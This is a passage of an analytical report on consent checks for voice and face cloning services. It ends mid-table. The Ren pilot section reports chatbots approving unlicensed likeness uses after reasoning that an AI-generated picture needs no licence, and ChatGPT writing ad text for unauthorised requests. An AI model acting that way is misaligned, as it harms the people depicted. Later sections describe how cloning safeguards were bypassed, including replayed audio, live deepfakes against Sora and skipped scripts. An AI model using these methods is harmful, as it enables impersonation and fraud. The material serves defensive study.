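In *Beloved Afterlives*, a study of services that imitate the dead, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also propose recording the basis of the permission, such as whether the person took part or a relative supplied the material. They would show the record to anyone with reason to contest the clone, without publishing private family details. The narrator should have a copy too, because otherwise only the service and the publisher would know the terms.

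One record may have to hold several permissions. People who enrol in YouTube's search for AI copies of their face agree to the search, and can separately let YouTube use their data to improve its software. They can revoke the second permission and keep the first. A cloning service could record separate permissions for making the clone, training its general models on the recordings, and measuring the narrator's voice for the comparison. For the last of these, Temoshok and colleagues already require identity-proofing companies to store a record of consent with the person's account and to publish how long they keep biometric data.

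The duration of consent matters partly because technology changes what people have agreed to. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports interviews with creative workers, almost all of whom thought AI could not yet replace their own work. Many worried that it would improve, and the paper concludes that asking for consent only once, at the start, may harm them later. A short term with the option to renew would give the narrator a chance to reconsider.

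### Whether one agreement can cover everything a clone might say

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that consent in its usual form can work for generative AI. People normally agree to something they can roughly foresee and can later stop. In their example, a voice actor provides recordings for audiobook narration, but the resulting model could also make that voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. Nobody can list in advance everything the model could make the voice say, so the actor can't have made an informed decision about it.

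Their second worry is withdrawal, because a recording's influence on a trained model is hard to remove without retraining. They discuss "machine unlearning", methods for removing the effect of particular data, but consider it difficult at scale and no help with material that people have already published. Their third worry is that someone who consents can end up with a copy that acts against their values, even though consent normally gives people control over how others see them.

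The first argument is convincing against a single, unlimited permission, but much weaker against a limited permission that the service enforces at each use. The narrator can agree to let a clone read a book they have read without foreseeing every sentence the clone could produce, as long as the service refuses everything else. Someone who signs away all uses may still be making a real choice, but it is closer to trusting the publisher than to agreeing with whatever the clone later says.

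How far the second argument applies depends on how the service makes the clone. If the narrator's recordings helped train a model that all customers share, removing them may require retraining the model. If the clone is a separate file or a small adaptation of a shared model, the service can delete it. Deletion by the service is less effective when the customer holds the clone, as with Google Cloud's voice cloning key.

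Pistilli and Trevelin describe how constant requests lead people to approve things without thinking, and NIST found the same weakness in phone approvals. Asking the narrator for approval once per book instead of once per sentence, and having software compare each request with that book's terms, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Checking each request

Hutiri and colleagues designed a system that makes this comparison when a user asks for an output. It has two AI agents and a database, the consent registry. The first agent identifies any people or works that the request refers to. The second looks them up in the registry and compares the stored conditions with the request. The system generates the output only if the request meets the conditions, and it logs the result along with any later downloads.

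In the example of "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice, the second agent finds no permission for the combination and refuses. The request would also have failed because the song has no entry, and the system treats a missing entry as a refusal. The first agent then helps the user rephrase the request as something Grimes allows.

Hutiri and colleagues assume that users have permission to use their own original material, such as a song they recorded, which leaves a gap in the design for cloning. If a publisher uploads recordings of a narrator and the request doesn't name the narrator, the agents don't know whose consent to look up. A cloning service would do better to attach the consent record to the clone when creating it, and to check that record whenever a request uses the clone.

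The registry would also let people see reports of requests the system had checked against their entry, so the narrator could notice one they didn't recognise.

Hutiri and colleagues raise several objections themselves. The owners of a song may disagree with each other, nobody has settled who would run the registry or how it would work across countries, and famous artists would probably benefit most. Some creative workers reject AI in their field no matter how detailed the consent is. The practical objections mostly apply to an industry-wide registry. A cloning company that keeps records only for its own clones avoids many of them, but it still needs software that can check whether a request fits the agreed terms.

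### Ren's test of five AI systems

In a pilot that appeared in November 2026, Ren, a researcher at Singapore Management University, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi through their public websites, using only pictures of Ren's own face. In 1,014 runs, a fictional company's marketing team asked to use the face in a printed conference programme or a paid skincare advertisement.

Most prompts came with a written licence record in one of six states:

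- granted for the requested use
- missing
- refused
- granted only for the other use
- granted, then withdrawn
- missing, with a note that the person had agreed verbally

In most runs Ren also supplied a rule that permitted the use of a real person's likeness only with a valid authorisation covering that purpose at that time. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. In the main test, the five systems allowed all 60 properly licensed requests. Across all the tests of licence states, they allowed none of the 540 requests that lacked a valid licence, which included requests in Chinese and requests with edited or AI-generated pictures.

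If the 540 runs were independent, the 3 ÷ n formula would put the true error rate below about 0.6%. But Ren ran the same few prompts and pictures repeatedly, so the runs were not independent and the result is less certain.

The systems did worse without the rule. Ren asked them to write instructions for an image generator and a caption for the advertisement, and showed them the licence record only for reference. They complied with 12 of 75 unauthorised requests, though none complied when the person had refused or withdrawn consent. ChatGPT accounted for nine of the 12. It added a caveat about the licence each time, but the finished text could still be used. A service that uses such a model to screen requests therefore needs to state the rule with every request.

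The most worrying errors happened with the rule in place. In these runs there was no licence, and Ren sometimes added a provenance record, a note of where a file came from. The systems allowed 0 of 29 requests without the note, 5 of 30 with it, and 8 of 30 when the note also named the requester as the file's copyright holder.

All 13 errors involved a picture that ChatGPT had generated from Ren's photograph and that the note described as AI-generated. For that picture, the systems allowed 5 of 15 requests with the first note and 8 of 15 with the second. In every case the stated reason was that an AI-generated picture did not show a real person, so the rule didn't apply. Nine of the 13 responses also marked the use as not authorised, so the systems had correctly identified that there was no licence but decided that none was needed. When the record contained a refusal, they allowed none of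 30 requests, even with the note. Claude made none of these errors, though it asked for verification on two requests that had a valid licence.

This matters for cloning because everything a clone produces is AI-generated. Ren recommends a rule that explicitly covers AI-generated and edited depictions of identifiable people, but did not test one. A simpler safeguard is to keep the model out of the decision where possible. Ordinary software can refuse any request without a current licence on file, so the model only has to judge whether the remaining requests fit the purpose of their licence.

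When permission was missing or unverified, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi usually blocked the request. Both responses prevent misuse, but asking gives an honest publisher a way to get the narrator's consent.

The pilot has serious limits. It used one person, one generated picture and three runs of each combination, so it shows that the error happens but not how often. Ren tested pictures, not voices, and the systems made decisions or wrote text without generating any likeness. They read the licence as plain text, and the study did not test whether they could spot a forged one. Ren alone settled the scores for the runs without a rule, starting from scores that Claude Code had proposed. Claude Code, made by the same company as one of the tested systems, also entered the prompts. Ren discloses a commercial project with Volcengine on authorised AI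 use of artists' likenesses.

### Telling the subject

If a dishonest requester gets past the first check, the service will go on enforcing a false record. Identity-proofing companies face a similar risk, so in NIST's guidelines Temoshok and colleagues require them to notify each person they proof, using a postal address or phone number they have validated. Email is enough only at the lowest assurance level. The notice must give the name of the service and the date of the proofing, and explain what to do if the recipient denies having taken part. If the recipient does deny it, the company must follow its fraud and complaints procedures.

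A cloning service could send the narrator a similar notice, with the publisher's name, the purpose and a way to object. The notice could work even if every detector failed, because the narrator knows whether they agreed. It would also help where customers can reuse consent recordings, as OpenAI's and D-ID's customers can, because the narrator would hear about each clone.

The hard part of notifying a narrator is getting the right address. The cloning service often has only the contact details that the publisher typed, and a dishonest publisher would type their own. The service would have to get the narrator's address some other way, such as from an identity check, or from their agent or union. Most people whose voices a stranger might copy have no agent or union, so without an identity check the notice may never reach them.

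Services also need a process for handling objections. Temoshok and colleagues require complaint procedures that are easy to find and use. Shi and DiFranzo want services to publish who may object, what evidence an objector needs, whether the service pauses the clone during the review, who decides, and whether there is an appeal. The service should also preserve the disputed material before removing it. Pausing immediately seems right in the narrator's case, because a late audiobook does less harm than a continuing impersonation. The service would still have to confirm that the objector is the narrator, since a rival could otherwise halt production by emailing a false objection.

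### When the subject can't consent in the usual way

People who have lost their speech can often still agree for themselves, but not by reading a sentence aloud. In identity proofing, a trained employee handles cases where the standard process doesn't suit someone, including people with disabilities. NIST calls this employee a trusted referee. Referees learn to recognise distress, confusion and coercion, and the company must record the evidence they saw and their decision. On a video call, a referee could watch the person type or sign their agreement.

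Old recordings still need a different check, because the person can't produce new speech for comparison. A relative could confirm whose voice they contain. NIST allows "applicant references" to vouch for someone's identity, and requires the company to verify the reference's identity to at least the same level as the applicant's. Vouching for a recording would extend that role modestly.

NIST requires companies to accept references when they verify the identity of anyone under 18. If a company needs to confirm the reference's relationship to the child, it must ask for evidence, such as a notarised power of attorney, and record it. A reference helps establish who the child is but may not have the authority to consent for them, so a cloning service would also need evidence of that authority. A parent's permission should probably expire when the child turns 18, so that the child, now an adult,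 can decide.

The dead can't consent to anything new, and services that imitate them often rely on the word of whoever uploads the material. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 systems, including 53 for dead people, 17 for pets, and 23 others, such as voice and persona tools, that could supply such services. In 82 of the 93, information about consent or authority was absent, vague or dependent on the requester's word. Of all 93 systems, 53 relied on the uploader's assertion, 14 had people record or create their own likeness in advance, and 11 described an identity check. Only 11 described a clear process for reporting impersonation or asking for removal. One person did most of the coding, the pages were mainly in English, and some services may have controls that they don't publish.

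Shi and DiFranzo's case studies show how much the situations behind an upload can differ. Michael Bommer, who was terminally ill, recorded 300 phrases for the company Eternos to use in building an interactive version of him. According to a German report, his wife would own it and could delete it. She was unsure whether she would use it. Joshua Barbeau made a chatbot from his dead fiancée's messages, and Shi and DiFranzo found no public evidence that she had authorised it. In 2024, synthetic videos of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang circulated online. His father asked for their removal and said nobody had consulted the family.

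Bommer's consent is the strongest of these, but it doesn't cover what happens if the company changes its model or closes. Shi and DiFranzo would give relatives and other affected people a right to have their objections reviewed, without giving each of them a veto. After a death, proof of identity and kinship can establish who is making a request but not what the dead person wanted, so the missing terms are best collected while the subject is alive and can say who takes over the clone and what it must never do.

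### Public registers and YouTube's likeness search

A person could also state their terms once, in public, instead of separately to each service. Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness* describes one attempt at this, a free public tool called the Human Consent Registry. Such a register protects people only if cloning companies check it, and it has to verify that whoever makes an entry is the person it covers.

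YouTube looks for copies after someone has published them, so its approach doesn't need the cloning company's cooperation. To enrol, a person submits a government ID and a selfie video and agrees to the biometric search. The software scans each new upload for the person's face and lists likely matches, and the person can then ask YouTube to remove a video. People who help run the person's channel can also send these requests. If the person leaves the programme, YouTube deletes their face data. Otherwise it keeps the data for up to three years after they last signed in.

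YouTube opened enrolment in its likeness detection tool to politicians and journalists in March 2026 (Axios, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026), and later to all creators over 18 (Biometric Update, *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*). In September it added voice matching to make the face search more accurate (Macdonald, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, 2026). On 4 December it began offering musicians and their representatives a search for AI imitations of their singing voices. The artist can request removal or leave the imitation up (Diab, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, 2026).

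Asking YouTube to remove an AI likeness doesn't guarantee removal, and YouTube allows parody and satire. A likeness claim can now also block a video, and the uploader can dispute the block on four kinds of grounds. The block does not put a strike, or penalty, on the uploader's account (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*).

YouTube learns from enrolment whose face to look for, but not which uses that person allows, so the person has to judge each match. The matches can include genuine footage. A clone stays online until its subject objects, which is the reverse of the default in Hutiri and colleagues' registry. YouTube asks for more proof from people searching for copies of themselves than some cloning services ask from people who want to copy someone else.

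The general search would be of little use to the audiobook narrator because it is built around faces and covers only YouTube. It would not find an unauthorised audiobook in a shop, and it might miss a cloned narration on YouTube if no face appears on screen.

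## How consent checks have been defeated or avoided

People who find an unauthorised copy of themselves online rarely learn how it was made, so most public evidence of defeated consent checks comes from researchers who set out to beat them, along with a few lawsuits and criminal cases. Someone can impersonate the subject, or trick or pressure the subject into taking part. They can also misuse an account or a job at the service, find a less protected route within the same service, or use a tool that has no check.

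### Six products in March 2025

Consumer Reports audited six free or cheap voice-cloning products with different safeguards against misuse. Using publicly available recordings, its researchers easily cloned an employee's voice with four of the six, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Consumer Reports.

| Product | Price of a clone | What the product required | Outcome |
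|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $5 | Self-declaration | Cloned |
| Speechify | Free | Self-declaration | Cloned |
| PlayHT | Free | Self-declaration | Cloned |
| Lovo | Free | Self-declaration | Cloned |
| Resemble AI | $1 | Audio recorded live | A replayed recording passed, but the clone was poor |
| Descript | Free | Recorded consent statement | No easy clone, but a fake statement could pass |

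The prices come from NBC Miami, which counts five products with easily bypassed safeguards because it includes Resemble AI. To open an account, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name, an email address or both, so a victim would have had little chance of tracing the customer.

According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, the audit was small, relied partly on the companies' own reports, and did not get answers from all of them. These limits hardly affect the result for the four products that relied on self-declaration, because ticking a box would have been enough to clone any other voice too. They matter more for Resemble AI and Descript, whose safeguards might do better or worse with a different speaker.

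By the end of 2026, Speechify was the only one of those four that had clearly replaced self-declaration, and its announcement covers only API customers. For them, it now requires the fresh phrase described earlier. Speechify also lets anyone test whether a clip carries its watermark, a hidden signal in the audio it generates. Consumer Reports had recommended both a watermark and a detection tool, but Speechify says it made the test public because of a California law.

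ElevenLabs still seems to rely on the customer's word for instant clones. In its reply to Consumer Reports, it pointed to other safeguards, including customer screening, signed data attached to its audio files and a list of several hundred public figures whose voices it blocks, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. The list doesn't protect a narrator who isn't famous, and it has not always blocked clones of public figures. ElevenLabs introduced it after someone used its tools to imitate President Biden, but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that the outlet was still able to clone Biden's voice in its own tests.

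PlayHT no longer operates. Meta bought it in July 2025 and shut down its API that December, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs. Customers lost access to their clones, but the clones may not have been deleted. Lovo, which the two New York voice actors sued, filed for bankruptcy.

### Imitating the subject

Resemble AI required customers to record audio in real time to make a first clone. Consumer Reports got past this check by playing a recording of an employee's voice, the simplest kind of presentation attack. However, IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the investigators didn't find the resulting clone "compelling". This was probably because Resemble AI built the clone from the live recording, so the attack degraded the source material. The result modestly favours designs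 like Hugging Face's, which use one recording for both the consent check and the clone, though it rests on a single voice. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "implemented robust safeguards".

Descript's consent statement was harder to fake, and NBC Miami calls it the only somewhat effective safeguard of the six. Consumer Reports pointed out that a clone from another service could read the statement. Comparing the voices would not help much, since a good clone usually matches the person it copies. Unless the service can recognise synthetic speech, an impostor could therefore pass its check by using a cloning tool with weaker safeguards.

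Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos that OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025, had the most elaborate check in these tests. A feature called "cameo" let people put their own face and voice into generated videos and give friends permission to do the same. According to *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025), published in TIME, OpenAI promised users "end-to-end" control of their likeness. To enrol, users had to scan their face, pass a liveness check by doing things such as turning their head and saying numbers, and state that they weren't impersonating anyone.

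Like YouTube's selfie, Sora's scan was both the evidence of consent and the source material for the copy, so the check depended almost entirely on whether the person on screen was real.

Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, says it beat Sora 2's identity check within 24 hours of the launch. Colman, the company's chief executive, describes the test in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*. The researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers to make synthetic versions that could respond live. Colman reports that every attempt succeeded and that Sora did not match the faces to its database of protected people. Colman doesn't say how many identities or attempts were involved, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on how often Sora would have caught such fakes. Colman also mentions several ways of delivering the fakes but doesn't say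 which were presentation attacks and which were injection attacks, so it is unclear what kind of detection Sora lacked.

Reality Defender's fakes could follow the app's instructions. If its account is right, this is direct evidence that a good score in tests with printouts and masks is a poor guide to how well a check detects synthetic faces that respond.

Reality Defender had a clear interest in the result. Colman ends the post by offering the company's product, and reports that its software flagged every fake with more than 95% confidence. The company made the fakes itself. The post gives no error rate for genuine people, so software that flagged every video would have done just as well. Reality Defender was also a partner of ElevenLabs, which competes with OpenAI in synthetic speech.

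OpenAI did not deny the bypass in its reply to TIME. A spokesperson said the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to get past the protections and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora. Colman told TIME that "any smart 10th grader" could work out which tools the company had used. OpenAI and Colman disagree about how much skill the attack took, which is the more important question because a check that only specialists can beat would still prevent most misuse. The attack took a specialist company less than a day, which is consistent with either account.

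The bypass would also have let an impostor use Sora's other protections against the real person. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people who had enrolled could see every video that showed their likeness, including other users' drafts, and could delete videos or withdraw permission. Those controls went to whoever held the account, so an impostor who enrolled a fake chief executive would have received them, and the real executive would not have been notified.

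### Tricking or pressuring the real subject

Someone deceived about how a recording will be used can still pass every check of match, presence and genuineness, as the allegations against Lovo illustrate. No cloning service checked Paul Lehrman's consent when he made his recordings, but he would presumably have read a few sentences if one had asked him to do so for research.

Consumer Reports, Reality Defender and the other researchers discussed here attacked software and did not try to deceive a subject, so their tests don't show how often deception would work. Stories from victims of phone scams suggest that it would work on careful people. In 2024, Consumer Reports asked the public about calls that imitated someone they knew. Brookman quotes one member who fell for a caller posing as a nephew despite more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work. Because Consumer Reports asked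 for such stories, they don't show how common the scams are. But a request to read a sentence into a phone should arouse less suspicion than a request for money.

The wording of the consent statement is the main defence that a service controls. Microsoft's statement mentions a synthetic voice, which a deceived narrator might notice, but xAI's string of unrelated words contains no such warning.

Pressure to consent is harder to counter because a recording may not show it. A service could, at almost no cost, limit how many times a requester may ask the same person for consent, to prevent repeated requests like those that wear people down at log-in.

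### Misusing an account or a job at the service

Services attach clones to accounts, so whoever controls the account usually controls the clone. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for US regulators, describes tests of Speechify and its voice-over website, Speechify Studio. Both required only an email address to open an account. Customers typed in a name when cloning a voice in Studio, and could type a different one for each clone. Studio offered cloning only to paying customers, but the testers could use a voice they had cloned there in Speechify's free service. A payment record can help identify who made a clone, but it may not identify who uses the clone on another service.

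The complaint is advocacy and asks regulators to act against Speechify, so its legal conclusions are only allegations. The tests of what the product accepted are simpler matters of fact, and Speechify could easily rebut the results or fix the product.

If the audiobook publisher builds an app on Speechify's API, Speechify can identify only the publisher, even if thousands of people use the app. Speechify now accepts an optional label for each end user, and if the publisher sends these labels, Speechify can block one abuser without cutting off the whole business.

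ElevenLabs requires narrators to create their own professional clones, which makes a narrator's account more valuable to a thief because it contains a high-quality clone that has already passed verification. The security of the narrator's log-in therefore matters as much as the voice comparison.

Employees can avoid the checks that apply to customers. The anonymous client who hired Lehrman allegedly worked for Lovo. If so, the company requested the voice itself and had no customer check to pass. A better liveness test would not have prevented this. Giving the subject a copy of the consent record might have exposed it, as might an outside audit of the recordings the company used to build its voices. Outsiders testing a website with their own accounts can't detect this kind of misuse.

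### Finding a less protected route

Speechify Studio asked customers to read a script aloud and then tick a checkbox. When the complaint's testers played a recording that didn't match the script, Studio accepted it. Customers could also skip the reading by uploading a file, which left the checkbox as the only consent check. The testers cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches, although customers had to confirm that they weren't submitting the voice of a celebrity or politician.

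The complaint argues that the script was worse than useless because customers would assume that it protected people. This argument has some merit. A narrator who sees a script-reading step might reasonably stop worrying, whereas a ticked box makes it obvious that nobody has checked. Any business that accepts a cloned voice on the service's assurance might be misled in the same way.

Speechify's September change, made two months after the complaint, may not have fixed this problem. Its description of the new rule covers requests that customers' software sends to its API but does not mention Studio. If Studio still works as the complaint described, a requester who can't pass the API's check can use Studio's website instead.

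A location-based rule can also check where the requester is when it should check where the person being copied is. Speechify's API now refuses to clone voices in some jurisdictions, based on the location of the server that sends the request. A narrator in a place with strict rules is not protected if the publisher's server is in a place where the API allows cloning.

Late in Sora's life, in March 2026, OpenAI said that people could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone in the picture consented. This self-declaration was a weaker safeguard than the live face scan the app asked for from anyone who wanted to enrol their own likeness.

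OpenAI partly compensated by restricting what people could do with the photographs. It applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made with an enrolled likeness, tightened those limits further for images of children, and always watermarked the videos when someone shared them. It also took measures to block public figures who had not enrolled. Limiting the output is sensible when the service can't check consent, and it may prevent the worst harms. But it does little for people who simply don't want to appear in AI videos, and this route affected private individuals most.

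OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, about a month after describing the photograph route, and scheduled the API to close on 24 September. The company wanted to move resources to more profitable work, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, so the closure is not evidence that the bypass forced OpenAI to act. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promises to delete users' data permanently after any final chance to export it. Deletion would remove likenesses that impostors had enrolled, but not videos people had already downloaded.

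On ElevenLabs, a requester who can't pass the voice verification for a professional clone can make an instant clone instead. The instant clone is lower quality, but it is probably good enough for a scam call over a bad phone line.

### Whether checks matter when anyone can download a model

Some developers publish cloning models that people can download and run on their own computers. No company sees their cloning requests, so none can ask for consent. A developer could put Hugging Face's consent gate in front of such a model, but anyone running their own copy could leave it out.

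A serious objection to consent checks is that an offender needs only one tool without a check, and downloadable models will remain available whatever the commercial services do. On this view, the checks take up honest narrators' and publishers' time and collect their biometric data without stopping offenders. Downloadable models may also help impostors pass existing checks, as Consumer Reports' comment on Descript implies.

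Claburn reported in The Register in March 2025 that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports audit, acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to press American companies to do better. The main argument for doing so is that open-source cloning takes more effort. In the audit, cloning a voice took a website, a recording and at most $5, whereas using a downloaded model means finding it, setting it up and having a suitable computer. If many offenders give up at that point, closing the easy route prevents their misuse, even though determined offenders carry on.

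How much consent checks can prevent depends on which tools offenders use. Brookman told the Senate that scammers used commercially available tools, many of them free or very cheap, in the vast majority of the cases in his testimony. In the best documented case, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs, a commercial tool, to make a fake recording of Biden telling people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. A year later, ElevenLabs was still accepting a self-declaration of consent.

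But this is the only voice-cloning case in which Brookman names the service used before drawing that conclusion. The other cases include parents and grandparents who heard what sounded like a relative in distress, and the managing director of a British energy company who wired $240,000 after a call from someone who sounded like the boss. The victims had no way of knowing which tool produced the voice.

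The sample probably also overrepresents commercial tools, because investigators can identify them more easily. Commercial services keep customer records, which don't exist for a model running on a private computer. The services' output can also carry identifiable traces. Brookman cites an analysis by the voice-security company Pindrop that identified the speech engine behind the Biden call.

Nobody knows how many scams involve cloning. US consumers reported losing $2.7 billion to impostor scams in 2023 and $3.5 billion in 2025, but these figures include every kind of impostor, and Claburn presumes that cloning accounted for a small part of the 2023 losses. A quarter of the 7,000 people surveyed by the security company McAfee in 2023 said they had experienced a cloned-voice scam or knew someone who had, which suggests that such scams are common. But people on a frightening phone call can't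 easily tell a clone from a good impression, and McAfee has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products.

On this evidence, the objection applies most strongly to organised criminals. Brookman describes overseas groups that use live face and voice swapping in romance scams. People who run fraud as a business can put in the time to learn a new tool, and presumably would if commercial services became difficult to use.

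Consent checks are more likely to stop people acting on impulse or a grudge. Police in Maryland arrested a former high school athletic director for allegedly using voice-cloning software to fake racist remarks by the school's principal. Someone who wants one convincing recording of a colleague may not be prepared to install and run a model to get it. A consent check would also force them to fake the colleague's agreement, which might make them reconsider.

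Brookman points out that some commercial products exist mainly for illegitimate uses such as voice impersonation. A Google search for impersonation tools returned several options, including sponsored results. If those products remain easy to find, stricter checks at ElevenLabs or Speechify would send offenders to another website rather than to a downloadable model. Making misuse harder therefore requires action against most of the easy tools, which one responsible company can't take alone.

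Consent checks may also make clones harder to detect and trace, by pushing offenders from the main commercial services to private computers. Those services can watermark their output, help other companies recognise it and block repeat abusers. According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs' synthetic speech made up about 20% of the 2025 training data of Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company. Detectors generally do worse on kinds of fake they haven't seen. The checks still seem worthwhile if they prevent a good deal of casual misuse, but nobody has measured how much they prevent or how much harder they make detection and tracing.

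Gedye's reply to the objection, made in March 2025, depends on downloadable models being noticeably harder to use than a website. The reply will weaken as these models become easier to install, because fewer offenders will give up at that step.

The reply about effort also leaves out requesters who are not criminals. The audiobook publisher could download a model too, but it has a contract with the narrator and a reputation to protect, and it could be sued. If it misuses the narrator's voice, it has probably made a mistake, and a service that asks the narrator directly would catch it, even when unchecked models are available elsewhere.

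## What levels of assurance are realistic

A service that asks the narrator directly for consent still has to decide how much evidence to demand. Stricter checks stop more impostors, but they cost more and turn away more honest people. Standards bodies handle the same trade-off in identity proofing by defining levels of assurance, so that an organisation can match its effort to the harm a mistake would cause.

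### NIST's three levels

Temoshok and colleagues define three identity assurance levels (IALs). They also allow for no identity proofing, in which case a company doesn't have to link an account to a real person. OpenAI's consent check would fall into that category, since OpenAI accepts whatever name the publisher types.

At every level, the company collects evidence of identity and confirms that it belongs to the applicant. NIST grades this evidence as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence comes from an issuer, such as a bank or mobile phone company, that followed formal procedures to confirm the holder's identity. Strong evidence must include a facial image or another biometric and come from an issuer under regular oversight. Superior evidence must also carry a digital signature that software can check, and staff must have attended the holder's enrollment with the issuer.

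| Level | Evidence | Link to the applicant | Attendance | What NIST wants it to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | For example, a code sent to an address on record, or a face comparison | Optional; remote or on-site | Automated mass sign-ups, invented people, stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Stricter methods, with or without biometrics | Optional; remote or on-site | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, social engineering |
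| IAL3 | Builds on IAL2 | At least one biometric collected | Trained employee, on-site | Advanced forgery and theft, advanced social engineering, later denial of having taken part |

An applicant can pass IAL1 without anybody looking at their face. Returning a code posted to the narrator's address would be enough. This check stops a fraudster who has bought a list of stolen personal details, but not a relative who opens the narrator's post.

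IAL2 is more demanding, but a company can still reach it without biometrics. A cloning service that buys IAL2 checks from a specialist should therefore ask which method the specialist uses. Without a face image, the service would know that the applicant really has the narrator's name but would have nothing to compare with the source material.

At IAL3, the employee can supervise in the room or through the company's own kiosk. The company controls the device in both cases, which removes the easiest place to inject false media. When staff collect a biometric on-site, they must also check the person's face or fingers for anything artificial. IAL3's protection against later denial would be useful to a cloning service, because a subject who regrets a deal might claim that somebody else made it.

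Temoshok and colleagues also require different routes to the same level to give comparable assurance overall. Cloning services could usefully adopt this rule. Microsoft would probably break it by accepting either a live recording or an uploaded file, as would any company whose website still skips a check that its API requires.

### Europe's two grades

Europe has its own grades, set out in *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), usually called TS 119 461. ETSI, a European standards organisation, wrote the specification for "trust services", such as companies that issue the certificates behind electronic signatures. The Baseline grade gives a substantial level of confidence in the person's identity, and the Extended grade gives a high one.

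NIST's IAL3 requires a trained employee and an on-site session, whereas someone can reach the European Extended grade from home without speaking to anyone. To reach Extended with software alone, a company has to read a digital identity document, such as the chip in a passport, and compare faces automatically. It can accept a printed document if both staff and software check the document and compare the faces. A video call in which an employee examines a printed document by eye alone reaches only Baseline, so a cloning service shouldn't assume that a video call is better than a well-protected automated check. ETSI strongly encourages companies to combine people and software.

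NIST limits the success rate of attacks to 7%, but ETSI sets no maximum. Each company states its own target, which must be at least as good as industry best practice, and keeps it up to date. The company must limit the number of retries and can't accept a pre-recorded video of the applicant's face. An accredited laboratory must test its defences against presentation and injection attacks by the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that. The injection attack test must be at the Substantial grade of CEN/TS 18099 for the Baseline level and at the High grade for the Extended level.

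The February 2025 version of the standard ETSI TS 119 461 is still current, according to a guide of the same name by Innovatrics, a company that sells identity checks. A successor, EN 319 461, was still a draft under review in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the 2025 version, with some changes, the EU's reference standard for identity checks before a company issues a "qualified" certificate. The rule applies from 19 August 2027.

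The specification covers only face biometrics, so meeting either grade does not show how well a company recognises voices.

### Grades for consent

No standard appears to define levels of assurance for consent to cloning. NIST grades confidence in an identity, ETSI limits its scope to trust services, and the ISO and CEN texts cover how to test defences against attacks.

When somebody applies on behalf of a company, ETSI's specification requires evidence proving that the application is a "willful act". It also lists, among its threats, an impostor who tricks or forces the real person into completing the check. Both passages concern willingness to enrol in a service, so they don't help a cloning service decide whether a narrator who agreed to one audiobook also agreed to the sequel.

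### A ladder of consent checks

The standards do make it possible to rank the designs described so far. The ranking below is an inference from the standards, not a standard itself, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each row adds to the checks in the rows above it. "Match" means the person taking the check is the person in the source material.

| Rung | What it adds | Which questions it helps answer | Whom it stops | Main cost |
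|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The requester ticks a box | None | Requesters who realise that they lack permission and won't lie | Seconds |
| Set statement | The subject records a fixed sentence, and software compares voices | Match; agreement to cloning in general | People who have recordings of the subject but no consent recording and no cloning tool | A few minutes; a voice template |
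| Fresh phrase | The sentence is new, expires, and names the requester and the use | Also agreement to this use, and some evidence of presence | People who reuse an old consent recording | The subject must be reachable; speech recognition errors |
| Protected live capture | The service's own app records video, with tested defences against presentation attacks, injection and synthetic speech | Also presence and genuineness | Most people using kinds of fake that a laboratory has tested | Face data; a suitable phone; more wrong refusals; supplier's fees |
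| Identity proofing | Documents and a face comparison, at IAL2 or an ETSI grade | The same, plus a verified name | People posing as a named subject; requesters with a contract for somebody else | Documents; more personal data |
| Attended proofing | A trained employee talks to the subject, by video or on-site | The same, plus some evidence of understanding and willingness | Some people who mislead or pressure the subject; on-site, most injection attacks | Appointments, wages, perhaps travel |

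No level of assurance establishes whether the agreement still holds when somebody uses the clone. That depends on the consent record, which a service can keep and enforce at any level. Having the narrator say a fresh phrase and then checking the consent record before every use may well protect the narrator better than an in-person interview whose result nobody looks at again.

The fresh phrase looks like the best value because it costs little more than a set statement and the narrator learns who wants the clone and what for. The next step up, protected live capture, is much more expensive, and its benefit depends on how good the detectors are.

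Apart from the name, the main benefit of identity proofing is a validated address or phone number, which the service can use to notify the real narrator. It adds no evidence that the narrator agreed to the copying.

The highest levels of assurance are the least certain. An employee on a video call can question the narrator, but injected video may still get through. An on-site session largely solves that problem but is impractical for most requests. For many purposes, a service would do better to spend the money on stronger live capture and a simple call about the terms than on either of these checks.

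### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests in a year, 1,000 of them from impostors. Its face comparison system only just meets NIST's limits for remote identity proofing, and each person gets one attempt.

| Who applies | Number | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
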